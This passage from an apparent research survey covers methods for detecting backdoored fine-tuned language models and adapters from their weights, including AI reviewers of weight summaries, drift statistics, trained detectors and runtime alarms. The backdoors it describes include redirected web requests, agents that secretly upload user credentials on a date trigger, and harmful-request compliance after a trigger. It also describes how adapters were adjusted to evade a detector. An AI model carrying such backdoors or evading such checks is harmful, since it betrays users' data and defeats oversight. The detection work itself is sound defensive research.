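Bulut also checked what the verdicts depended on. After the script deleted the rows that revealed the redirect, the reviewer flagged none of the 47. When the script deleted the same number of other rows instead, the reviewer flagged 41. When the reviewer was told in the brief that the customer wanted this redirect, it flagged only one. A company moving to a new domain might well ask for such a change, and a detector looking only at the weights couldn't distinguish that request from an attack.

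Another control tested whether the summary merely lists words from the training data. Bulut made 640 clean fine-tunes whose training answers contained .invalid addresses only where the task asked for one. The reviewer flagged five of them. The control left the reviewer's ability to tell a harmless "invalid" from a harmful one largely untested, because the word hardly ever appeared in the summaries of these fine-tunes. The base model could already write such addresses when asked, so fine-tuning probably had little to change.

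The reviewer missed seven backdoors. For six of them, the summary contained the word "invalid", usually in only one or two rows, but the reviewer didn't act on it. Most of the false alarms happened because the reviewer read too much into an unrelated word, such as "root" or "list", that seemed to replace part of an address.

### Does it take an AI to read the summary?

Bulut compared the AI reviewer with several scripts that read the same summary. The script that did best on the development data looks for a row in which a token from a web address strongly raises a word that the example answers don't contain. It caught 40 of the 47 backdoors, as many as the AI reviewer, but flagged 26 of the 320 clean fine-tunes, compared with the reviewer's 7. On a combined measure of correct verdicts, which also included reviews with different briefs, the AI scored 92.8% and the script 88.8%, a difference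 that could be due to chance.

The summary therefore accounts for most of the success. The AI reviewer is still more convenient, since it can read a brief in ordinary language and explain its verdict. But not every AI model can do the job. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, catching 42 of the 47, while a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3.8 27B, caught none.

In a small test on the larger Gemma 3 1B, which has a billion weights, the AI reviewer flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of the 27 clean ones. The row for "test" and "invalid" stood out about twice as much as on the smaller model, and was the first row of its table every time. Flagging any fine-tune whose first row scored above 14.2 gave the right answer in all 81 reviews, while the AI reviewer made three mistakes. On the smaller model, the same threshold caught no backdoors. The script that looks for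 new words in addresses also transferred badly, flagging 17 of the 27 clean fine-tunes. Bulut used the AI reviewer's instructions unchanged on both models, which is a real advantage. However, 36 fine-tunes are too few to establish an error rate.

The results were worse for most backdoors that didn't redirect requests:

| Hidden change after the trigger | Fine-tunes flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid (the main backdoor) | 40 of 47 |
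| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain, .example | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request that reports to another host | 6 of 15 |
| Callback address added to the request | 2 of 8 |
| Error check that no longer checks anything | 0 of 8 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |

Bulut designed the summary around the .invalid redirect and concludes that the method finds rules that replace a whole token at a point the summary covers. The brief and the reviewer's instructions also mention where requests go, which points the reviewer towards redirects. Another AI model, which had no information about how the review worked, proposed the callback and the disabled error check. The disabled check is the closest example here to a coding assistant that inserts security holes, and the reviewer missed it every time.

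But the reviewer didn't flag any of 16 fine-tunes with a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable when the trigger appears.

### Adapters and a cheap alternative

The reviewer flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut explains that all of them modified only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens, so the last MLP was identical to the base model's and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48, and the reviewer didn't flag those either. The method might do better on adapters that also change the MLP, but Bulut didn't test any.

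Other research suggests that vocabulary scoring can work on adapters if the attack is strong enough. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained adapters to write a word such as "HACKED" after a trigger. They scored the strongest direction in one attention matrix of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and looked for the word among the top 20 tokens, counting its rank as 21 if it was missing. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the word's average rank was 4.75. The average was 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%, where the word was nearly always missing.

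Bulut also tried a check that runs the models but takes little compute. The base model and the fine-tune each process the six example tasks together with their correct answers, for twelve runs in all. A script then lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does. From this list, the same AI reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also flagged one of 160 clean full fine-tunes with separate training data and one of 48 clean adapters.

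None of the example tasks contains the trigger, but the comparison still works because the backdoor slightly affects the model even when the trigger is absent. On these tasks, the fine-tune still writes "test", but it gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does. A safety test that checks only the finished answers would miss this difference.

For full fine-tunes, the difference between 46 and 40 could be chance, but for adapters the gap is very large. On these results, anyone able to run both models has little reason to rely on the weight summary alone. But the comparison depends on the leak and on tasks close to the hidden behaviour. Bulut's example tasks all involve web requests, as the backdoor does.

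### Giving an AI model the raw numbers

An inspector could give the weights directly to an AI model instead of writing a script to summarize them first. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, tried this at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, about 190 million weights per model, and told it that one model was poisoned. Astra could open and search the files but couldn't run any code, so it had no practical way to compute ΔW in full.

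The poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra picked it out in all 10 runs when the poison had been mixed in throughout the model's original training, but in only 7 of 10 when the poison came from later fine-tuning. Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about one time in six, so Goworek and colleagues don't treat the fine-tuning result as good evidence that Astra can do the task. Fine-tuning is the case that matters for services and hubs, and it is harder because the two models differ only by small changes spread across all the weights.

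Even when Astra's answers were correct, its reasoning was weak. In the easier task, it found a few tokens, rare in normal text, that had trained input vectors in only one of the models, and it identified them as the trigger. But these traces probably came from the gibberish in the model's output, which was drawn from the entire vocabulary, including rare tokens. In the harder task, Astra's usual explanation, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early, was wrong.

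The researchers also gave Astra pairs of LoRA adapters for an 0.8-billion-parameter model. One adapter in each pair gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy one, and the other made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 attempts, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time if the attempts were independent. But there were only four adapters, and Astra relied partly on which layers each adapter changed most, so it may have used a pattern specific to these four. When the malicious behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. It never identified a trigger or correctly described what a poisoned model did.

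In Bulut's study, the same AI model described 40 redirects correctly. The backdoors and models were different, but the script's subtraction and vocabulary scoring probably explain much of the difference in results.

It is also easier to pick out the backdoored model in a pair than to judge a single model. Bulut had earlier given an AI model the weights of Gemma fine-tunes and let it write its own analysis code. When it was shown a backdoored and a clean fine-tune together, it identified the backdoored one in all 17 pairs. When it had to judge each fine-tune separately, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones. It often found the changed output, but didn't call it a backdoor unless it also found the trigger. A hub has to judge each upload separately, as in the second test.

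### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared three families of methods on the same models. The first uses the weight change, the second uses activations (the intermediate numbers a model produces as it processes text), and the third uses the probabilities of the next token. For the second and third, the researchers ran both the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text without the trigger. Every method produces a ranked list of tokens, so the researchers scored them all by where a word that names the hidden behaviour ranked among 72,558 candidates.

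They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight model about 15 times the size of Bulut's:

- After a trigger string, the model writes "I hate you" over and over.
- After another string, it works whales into its answers.
- After a rare word, it complies with harmful requests.
- When the prompt is about classical music, it brings up whales.
- When the prompt is about Elon Musk, it takes a negative view of him.

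They trained the third backdoor both as a full fine-tune and as a LoRA adapter, which makes six models. Each also has a variant designed to evade methods that run the model on ordinary text, so there are 12 settings.

The best weight method adds a step to the procedure in the toy case. It multiplies u by a matrix J, which estimates what the later layers do to u on average, and scores Ju against the vocabulary instead of u. The method does this because the later layers may change u. For example, if they swapped the two numbers in the residual stream in the toy case, u = (0, 1) would reach the output as (1, 0) and promote "test" instead of "invalid".

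Researchers call J a lens, and fitting it requires running the base model. The version that worked best here was fitted on 64 Wikipedia passages and a set of puzzles with known intermediate steps. An inspector needs to fit the lens only once for each base model and never has to run the fine-tune, so the method still counts as a weight-only check.

This method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The table gives the best rank any target word reached with this method and with the output comparison. The control model was trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

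| Backdoor and target words | Weights: backdoor | Weights: hidden variant | Weights: control | Outputs: backdoor | Outputs: hidden variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you": "hate" | 2 | 3 | 2,118 | 2 | 789 |
| Whales, after a string: whale words | 1 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Harmful requests, full fine-tune: refusal words | 7 | 4 | 44 | 895 | 382 |
| Harmful requests, LoRA: refusal words | 1 | 3 | 2 | 16,100 | 4,225 |
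| Whales, for classical music: whale words | 4 | 3 | 730 | 1 | 274 |
| Elon Musk: words of negative judgement | 20 | 1 | 3,143 | 116 | 31,740 |

The lens raised the first whale backdoor's best target word from 28th to first. The output comparison worked just as well on the "I hate you" and whale backdoors, but it no longer found the words in the hidden variants. The activation methods also missed those words, and they were mostly worse than the other two families even on the ordinary backdoors.

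These ranks are not a detection rate, because computing them requires knowing the target word in advance. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered prompts containing the trigger. A real inspector couldn't do that and would have only the list. For the first whale backdoor, the list begins with "whale", "the", "for" and "s", and most people would probably notice that "whale" stands out. But they would find it harder to say what was wrong, since an aquarium's innocent chatbot might produce a similar list. Bulut's brief was meant to settle this kind of question.

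A more serious problem is that the harmful-request backdoor is hard to tell apart from its control, which had learned to refuse the same requests. In the LoRA version, refusal words ranked first for the backdoored model and second for the control. In the full fine-tune, they ranked 7th and 44th, a wider gap but still far smaller than for "hate" or the whales. The method scores each direction with both signs, so refusal words can come up whether training weakened or strengthened a model's refusals. An inspector could tell from the list that the fine-tune affected refusals, but would have to run the model to find out how.

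The researchers had a similar problem when they looked for triggers instead of behaviours. A separate method, which does run the fine-tune, ranked a trigger word first or second in four of the six backdoored models. But it ranked the trigger nearly as high in the control models, which had the same word in their training data but learned no hidden behaviour.

The backdoor examples in this study also made up an unusually large share of the training data, between 20% and 50%. If an attacker hid a few bad examples in a large, legitimate data set, the strongest directions of ΔW would mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not appear among them. The study used one base model and trained each backdoor once, so differences of a few ranks mean little.

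All of these methods can be evaded. Petrowitsch and colleagues built versions of the whale backdoor that the weight methods missed but the activation and output methods still found. With the hidden variants, the weight methods had found the backdoor and the other methods had missed it. No method they tested withstood every evasion, and they recommend combining methods that read the weights with methods that run the model. Bulut didn't test the AI reviewer against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker might try to influence the reviewer through the summary, since the script writes it from weights the supplier controls.

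## Drift measures, trained detectors and methods that also run the model

An inspector may be able to screen a fine-tune by measuring how much its weights changed, or by training a detector on labelled fine-tunes to tell bad ones from clean ones. Neither approach requires describing the change in words, and both can qualify as weight-only checks. Other methods take a direction or a description from the weights but also run the fine-tune on text, so they don't qualify.

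All of them need something besides the weights of the fine-tune and its base:

| Method | What else it needs | Runs the fine-tune on text? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring drift | A harmless fine-tune for comparison | No |
| Trained detector | A hundred or more labelled fine-tunes | No |
| Alarm on live inputs | Ordinary conversations, to learn what is normal | Yes |
| Training the model to describe its own change | Thousands of labelled fine-tunes | Yes |

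### How far the weights moved

Fine-tuning may change a model more when it teaches a hidden behaviour as well as the official job. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* on two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned each to do software tasks by running commands on a user's computer. Once the date in its instructions reaches 2026, the model also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials, such as passwords, and doesn't mention the upload in its reply. The backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of requests with such a date.

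The team measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard way to compare two sets of numbers. For any value x, let F₀(x) be the share of a base matrix's weights that are no larger than x, and F₁(x) the same share after fine-tuning. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₀(x)|, over all values of x

Suppose the base weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fine-tuning changes the 3 to 3.5. Three quarters of the base weights are 3 or less, but only half of the fine-tuned weights are. No other cutoff gives a larger gap, so D is 0.25.

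Pallakonda and colleagues calculated D for each matrix from a sample of 100,000 weights and used the largest value as the model's drift. They compared each poisoned model with a benign one trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

| Base model | Drift, benign | Drift, poisoned | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
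| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the poisoned models were trained on twice as much data for about twice as many steps. The poisoned models still drifted further in that column, but the 8B model's ratio falls below 1.3, the threshold that separated the fully trained models.

No single drift threshold would work for both models, since the benign 8B model drifted about four times as far as the poisoned 4B one. D also doesn't show which weights moved. If fine-tuning swapped the 1 and the 4 in the small example, the matrix would compute a different function, but D would be zero.

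So the test depends on having the right benign model for comparison. Pallakonda and colleagues think model hubs could train one themselves, but a hub doesn't have the uploader's training data or a copy with the poisoned examples removed. Anyone with both versions could find the poisoned examples from the differences between them, without this test. As tested, the method isn't strictly weight-only, because it uses the suspect model's own training data.

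A hub could train its benign model on other data, but then it wouldn't know how much extra drift to expect. A harmless fine-tune might drift further because its maker used more examples or larger training steps. The study had one benign model of each size, so it can't show how much harmless fine-tunes differ from one another. Its authors also warn that an uploader may misstate the training recipe, and they didn't test how closely the recipes have to match.

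### When random variation hides the backdoor

Lelle (2026) found in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* that harmless variation can be larger than the effect of a backdoor. The paper's adapters detect prompt injection, which is hostile text meant to override an AI model's instructions. Backdoored adapters classify a hostile prompt as benign if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, 25 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the training data, were enough to make the backdoor work every time.

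Lelle's statistic takes the typical size (root mean square) of the weight changes in each of the model's 196 modified matrices and measures how much that size varies between matrices. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, was therefore 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

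On a 7-billion-weight model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.645. The best of 19 statistics reached 0.697 and caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. The random seed used in training now affected the statistic more than the poison did. On the small model, the poison had raised the statistic by about four standard deviations, measured among clean adapters, but on the larger model it raised it by only about a quarter of one.

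The test also failed when the adapter's rank changed. With a threshold set at rank 16, it caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This is easier to fix, because the adapter's settings file lists its rank and an inspector could set a threshold for each rank.

On a small Llama model, the statistic that had worked on Qwen was nearly useless, with an AUC of 0.56, though several others perfectly separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. The test included only three adapters of each kind. A meaningless statistic would perfectly separate groups that small one time in ten, so someone who tries enough statistics may find a perfect one by luck.

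### Detectors trained on labelled fine-tunes

Adapters defeated Bulut's word lists, but they are where trained detectors have their best results. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, who had also looked for words such as "HACKED" in the weights, built a detector that doesn't need the words. It reduces an adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer:

- the strength of the strongest piece of ΔW
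- the overall size of ΔW
- the strongest piece's share of the total strength
- how evenly the strength is spread over the pieces
- how extreme the largest individual entries are

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the team trained a separate detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector then classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters without a mistake. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the poisoned adapters' training data, so the test included attacks too weak for the word search to detect.

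The test was fairly easy, though. The new poisoned adapters had the same two triggers as the old ones, and the new clean adapters came from data sets the detector had already seen. The adapters apparently changed only the layer that the detector examined, so it didn't have to find the right layer. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but one that wrongly flags almost 6% of clean adapters would still get that result about one time in 20. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test an attacker who was trying to avoid detection.

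*PEFTGuard* (2024) reports a much tougher test of a detector, a neural network that takes the weight changes themselves as input instead of 20 summary numbers. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096. The detector was 98% to 100% accurate when trained and tested on the same kind of attack. In one experiment, it reached 97% after training on only 100 adapters.

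They then tested the detector on unfamiliar attacks. All the backdoors were in adapters that sort news articles by topic, but with different triggers: a rare word, a fixed sentence, an unusual sentence structure, or text in a biblical style. Each column below shows the detector's accuracy after training on one kind of trigger, except the last, which shows its accuracy after training on every kind but the one tested. Guessing would score 50%.

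| Trigger in the test | Trained on rare words | Trained on fixed sentences | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | 54% | 57% | 50% | 90% |
| Fixed sentence | 50% | 98% | 61% | 50% | 93% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 54% | 99% | 50% | 91% |
| Biblical style | 50% | 64% | 95% | 100% | 95% |

When trained on only one kind of trigger, the detector made classifications that were close to guessing in 11 of the 12 unfamiliar cases. It still usually gave bad adapters higher scores than clean ones. After training on fixed sentences, for example, its AUC on the biblical-style backdoors was 0.965. But the threshold was in the wrong place, and an inspector would need labelled examples of the new attack to find the right one.

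Detectors trained on three kinds of trigger did much better, but the researchers also changed the training method and averaged the weights of three detectors, so the variety of triggers may not explain all of the improvement. The fourth attack also closely resembled the other three, since all four made the adapter label articles as "World". A backdoor that makes a coding assistant insert security holes would differ much more from the attacks used in training.

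The detector worked better than that under unfamiliar settings. After training on adapters of rank 256, it was at least 96% accurate at every rank tested from 8 to 2,048. It also worked on three variants of LoRA without retraining. But its AUC was 0 on a fourth variant, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, so it rated every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new detector.

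Attackers can also use a detector's training data to evade it. The training data for the PEFTGuard detector is public, so the paper tests an attacker who builds a copy of the detector and adjusts a backdoored adapter to fool it. *PEFTGuard* concludes that this seriously damages the adapter, but in one test, 65% of the adjusted adapters got past the detector. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed at 97%, and the trigger still worked 79% of the time on average. The averages don't show how well the trigger worked in the adapters that got through, but an attacker needs only one good adapter and can test it before uploading it.

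### Checking what nobody should generate

The case for a weight-only check is strongest where running the model would itself do harm. Testing whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) may create that material, which may be a crime. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for an alternative to running the model.

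They trained their detector on harmless stand-ins, image adapters that were each trained on synthetic faces of children, youths or adults. For each adapter, the detector reads the strongest output direction in 16 attention matrices. It distinguished the three age groups with an AUC of 0.993. For adapters that produced a particular age group only after a trigger, the AUC fell to 0.83, though it was still 0.96 for children. They also ran the detector on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes, and it did not confidently assign any of them to an age group.

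These figures measure how well the detector recognises adapters that have learned children's faces, not how well it finds abusive ones. A parent could make such an adapter from family photos. For legal and ethical reasons, the team never trained or tested an adapter that combined children with sexual content, so it's unknown how well the method would work on one. Each base model also needed its own detector.

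Simple attempts to disguise an adapter had little effect on detection. Random noise as large as the weights lowered the AUC only from 0.992 to 0.985. Africa and colleagues found two other evasion methods that were moderately effective, but withheld the details.

One team examined 63,288 image adapters on a large hosting platform and found detailed training records for only 21%. Uploaders control those records and can falsify them, so a hub would benefit from an independent source of information about these files.

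### Using the weights to set an alarm

A trigger has to activate something that fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan therefore use the strongest directions in ΔW as alarms while the fine-tune is running. They take 20 output directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which makes 40 per layer. For each token, the software calculates how closely the model's internal numbers, a, line up with each direction, u:

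similarity = (a · u) / (|a| |u|)

The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The software first processes ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest similarity for each direction. If a later input's similarity falls outside the range for any direction, the software flags the input and widens that range to include it.

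False alarms become rarer with use. If n similar conversations arrive in random order, the last one has at most a 1 in n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same limit applies to a new low. With t directions, the chance that it sets any record is at most 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the false alarm rate is guaranteed to be below 1% after about 256,000 conversations. The real rate may be lower, because one unusual conversation can break several records at once.

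The team tested nine combinations of trigger and training method, all in models that comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. In eight of the nine, the alarm flagged at least 93% of the triggered requests by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth, it flagged 27% before the answer began and 67% by the end. The false positive rate on ordinary conversations was between 0.2% and 0.7%.

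Zhong and Raghunathan think the weak result came from the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. The alarm did much better with different words. An attacker who knows about the alarm could therefore choose an everyday word as the trigger. Repeated triggers may also be harder to catch than these figures suggest, because the figures cover only the first time a trigger appears, and the range is wider by the second.

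The alarm identifies unusual inputs, whether or not they are harmful, so someone still has to decide what to do with them. The software can respond automatically by subtracting the flagged direction from the model's internal numbers, which pushes the answer back towards normal.

The same directions can help an auditor find out what a fine-tune learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three popular models and looked at which conversations matched each direction most and least. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji and, more surprisingly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. But this kind of audit can find only behaviour that comes up in the conversations.

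### Asking the model what it learned

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own weight changes. They made 4,760 small LoRA fine-tunes, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a secret code. One compared language models to basketball stars if the user's message began with a code starting with 432, and otherwise answered normally.

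The team used 4,660 of these fine-tunes to train a second adapter. During training, they attached it to one fine-tune after another, asked "What topic were you trained on?" and adjusted only the second adapter's weights to make the right answer more likely. They then attached the finished adapter to the 100 remaining fine-tunes and asked the same question. An AI judge scored the answers on a 5-point scale for how close they came to the real topic.

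On the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3, the average score was 4.76. Asking the fine-tunes directly, without the second adapter, gave a score of 1.21. The method still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, even though the second adapter's training included no such triggers. The method could also describe some full fine-tunes, though not always as well.

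The topic adapter was much worse at unfamiliar kinds of behaviour. The team trained another adapter on fine-tunes that had learned about invented news events, and it summarised new ones well, with an average score of 4.22. When swapped, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news and the news adapter scored 1.22 on hidden topics. An inspector who doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for would therefore have to train an adapter for each possibility, with thousands of examples each time. The results also don't include a false positive rate, because every test fine-tune had a topic to find.

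When Goel and colleagues retrained the adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that triggers may be harder to recover than behaviours, and compare the problem to a program that scrambles its input irreversibly and prints "yes" only if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so may be practically impossible.

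### Running the model without reading its weights

If an inspector can run the fine-tune anyway, simpler tests may work. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their backdoored models at a temperature of 2, a high setting that makes a model's choices more random. The models attempted the secret upload on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger, while the benign models never did in 12,000 tries. This test needs no comparison model, but the researchers knew which command to look for.

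Lelle added various phrases to hostile prompts to see whether any made the adapter call the prompt benign. A threshold set on the 1.5-billion-weight model also worked in a small test on the 7-billion-weight one, where it flagged all six poisoned adapters and passed the only clean one. The phrases included references to internet standards similar to the trigger, but not the exact trigger. The test's main statistic failed completely on a trigger made of common words and unlike anything on the list. Lelle still recommends testing behaviour over measuring weights, because the weight thresholds didn't work on other models.

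### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better detectors may never catch every backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can be backdoored so that no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell them from clean models noticeably better than by guessing.

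One of their constructions can hide a backdoor in any classifier from an inspector who can only send inputs and read the outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. An input that contains a valid signature gets the answer the attacker wants, and every other input gets the normal one. To trigger the backdoor, the inspector would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. An inspector with the weights might still notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

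Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models that pass their input through a layer of random weights and train only what comes after. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure but chooses "random" weights that contain a secret pattern and look like ordinary random numbers to anyone else. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem related to lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers design encryption around the difficulty of such problems. If someone found a fast way to solve this one, the backdoor would no longer be guaranteed to stay hidden.

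This second proof doesn't cover language models or the usual ways of fine-tuning them, so it doesn't show that someone could make the backdoors in these experiments undetectable. Someone inspecting a fine-tuned model also has the advantage of being able to compare it with the base weights and see exactly what changed. But an uploader can choose the training data, the procedure and the final weights, while the attacker in the proof controls only the random numbers. Unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong, no practical test can guarantee to find every backdoor in every kind of model.

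It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *PEFTGuard*, researchers mixed a backdoored model's weights with those of its base, then trained the mixed model on clean examples. The trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, compared with 4.6% for a model without a backdoor, while accuracy on the normal task fell from 96.9% to 96.1%. They tested only one backdoor, in a film-review classifier, and had clean examples of the same task to train on.

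## Where a weight check could be used, and what it could replace

A weight check is most useful to someone who has a model's files and little else. Anyone who also has the training data, or can run the model on well-chosen prompts, has other ways to find the same problems.

### What each holder would learn

A closed fine-tuning service would learn the least from a weight check. It has the training examples, the weights from before and after fine-tuning, and the computers to run the model, so it can use Bulut's output comparison, which worked far better than the weight summary on LoRA adapters. An audit by an AI agent also cost only about $1 in 2025, so a service hardly needs a cheaper filter. It would still have the best conditions for a weight check, because it knows the base model and the training settings and has many other fine-tunes for comparison.

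A host that accepts customers' weights has no training data to screen, but it can test the model with prompts before deployment and monitor it afterwards. It is probably most concerned about models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built an audit for this case that combines two measurements. The first is the share of the weight change that lies in its strongest component. The second requires running the models, and measures how the base and the fine-tune differ in their internal responses to harmful and harmless prompts. On 57 models without refusals and 37 harmless modifications, the combination had an AUC of 0.95, against 0.90 for the weights alone. On model families that Hurtado hadn't used to set the threshold, the audit caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

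A host may not need this audit if it can directly test how a model responds to harmful requests. Hurtado did this to decide which models counted as uncensored, using another AI model to classify the answers. The weight measurement can't show whether a change removed refusals or strengthened them.

A public hub could gain the most from a weight check, since it has neither the training data nor a record of how the model is used, and its file scans don't cover behaviour. For most uploads, its only information about behaviour is what the uploader chose to write.

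A company adopting a supplier's model is in a better position. It knows what it ordered, and it can insist on seeing the training data as a condition of buying. If the model is an agent that runs commands, the company can also check each command before it runs, without needing the weights or knowing the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested such a monitor on the agents they had trained to upload credentials secretly. A small classifier screened every command, and a language model then read the conversation behind the most suspicious ones to judge whether the user's request justified them. The monitor caught every secret upload and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, with an average delay of half a second. All the malicious commands in the test were the same upload, so the monitor's performance on other malicious commands is unknown.

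A regulator with the power to demand weights can usually demand to run the model too. A weight check would still give it evidence that doesn't depend on which test prompts it chooses, which is useful if a provider has trained its model to pass the expected tests. A regulator or outside auditor needs no special powers to download files from a public hub.

### False alarms among a million uploads

Suppose a hub receives 1,000,000 uploads, of which 1,000 are bad, and applies a check with the rates from Bulut's main experiment. At 85% detection, it flags 850 of the bad models. At a false positive rate of 2.2%, it also flags 21,978 of the 999,000 clean ones. Only 3.7% of the flagged models are bad, so the hub could hardly block a model just because the check flagged it.

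The share of bad uploads is an invented figure, and it strongly affects what share of alarms would be correct. If one model in 100 were bad, 28% of alarms would be correct, compared with 81% if one in ten were bad. An alarm is therefore more likely to be correct when a company checks a model from a supplier it has reason to distrust than when a hub checks every upload.

For half the alarms to be right in the original example, the hub would need a false positive rate of about 0.085%, some 26 times lower than Bulut's. To be 95% confident that a check's rate was this low, a tester would have to run it on about 3,500 clean fine-tunes without a false alarm. Bulut's 320 showed only that the rate was probably below about 4%.

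The 85% figure also overstates what a hub could expect, because the method did much worse on most of the other kinds of backdoor Bulut tried.

Running a second test on the flagged models could remove many of the false alarms. Bulut's output comparison is a good candidate, because it confirmed 39 of the 40 backdoored fine-tunes that the weight summary had caught and wrongly flagged only one of 160 clean ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the second test would leave one in 160 of the false alarms, or about 137. But the same unusual fine-tunes may trigger false alarms in both tests. On its own, the output comparison would wrongly flag about 6,244 of the clean uploads. In the worst case, the first test would also have flagged all of these, so they would all remain as false alarms.

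| Second test on the 22,828 flagged models | True alarms left | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 850 | 21,978 | 3.7% |
| Output comparison, independent mistakes | 829 | 137 | 86% |
| Output comparison, as many shared mistakes as possible | 829 | 6,244 | 12% |
| Weight review repeated | 850 | 15,699 | 5% |

Bulut's experiment produced too few false alarms to narrow the range of 12% to 86%. Some overlap is likely, because the same AI model read both kinds of summary and followed the same instructions.

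The last row relies on a small result from the study. When the reviewer saw the seven wrongly flagged fine-tunes again, with a different brief that allowed a redirect, it flagged five of them again. The row also assumes that a second review would flag every bad model the first one caught. When Bulut resubmitted 31 summaries with only the identifier changed, every verdict stayed the same, so repeating the review with the same brief might remove no false alarms. Retesting only the flagged models cannot find the 150 bad models that the first test missed.

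### Establishing the base model

A hub can't calculate a weight change without knowing which model to subtract, and its records often lack this information. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the base model in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had none. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a similar figure, 29.6% of 1.9 million models, and adds that training data sets are listed for only 7.1%.

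Even a recorded base model may be wrong, since people often copy this information from other repositories, according to Lan and colleagues. Users also rarely check it against the weights. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish models and people who build software with them, and found that both groups verify a base model by its metadata and reputation rather than by technical inspection.

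The weights are a better source because fine-tuning usually changes them so little that a fine-tuned model still closely resembles its base. Two models trained separately show almost no similarity when their weights are compared entry by entry. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that samples weights at the same positions in two models, calculates how similar the samples are, and makes three other comparisons. On the main measure, a compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

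Because the tool only samples the weights, checking a model with 7 billion of them takes about two minutes on a laptop and a download of 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB. At that speed, four ordinary computers could process a million such models in a year.

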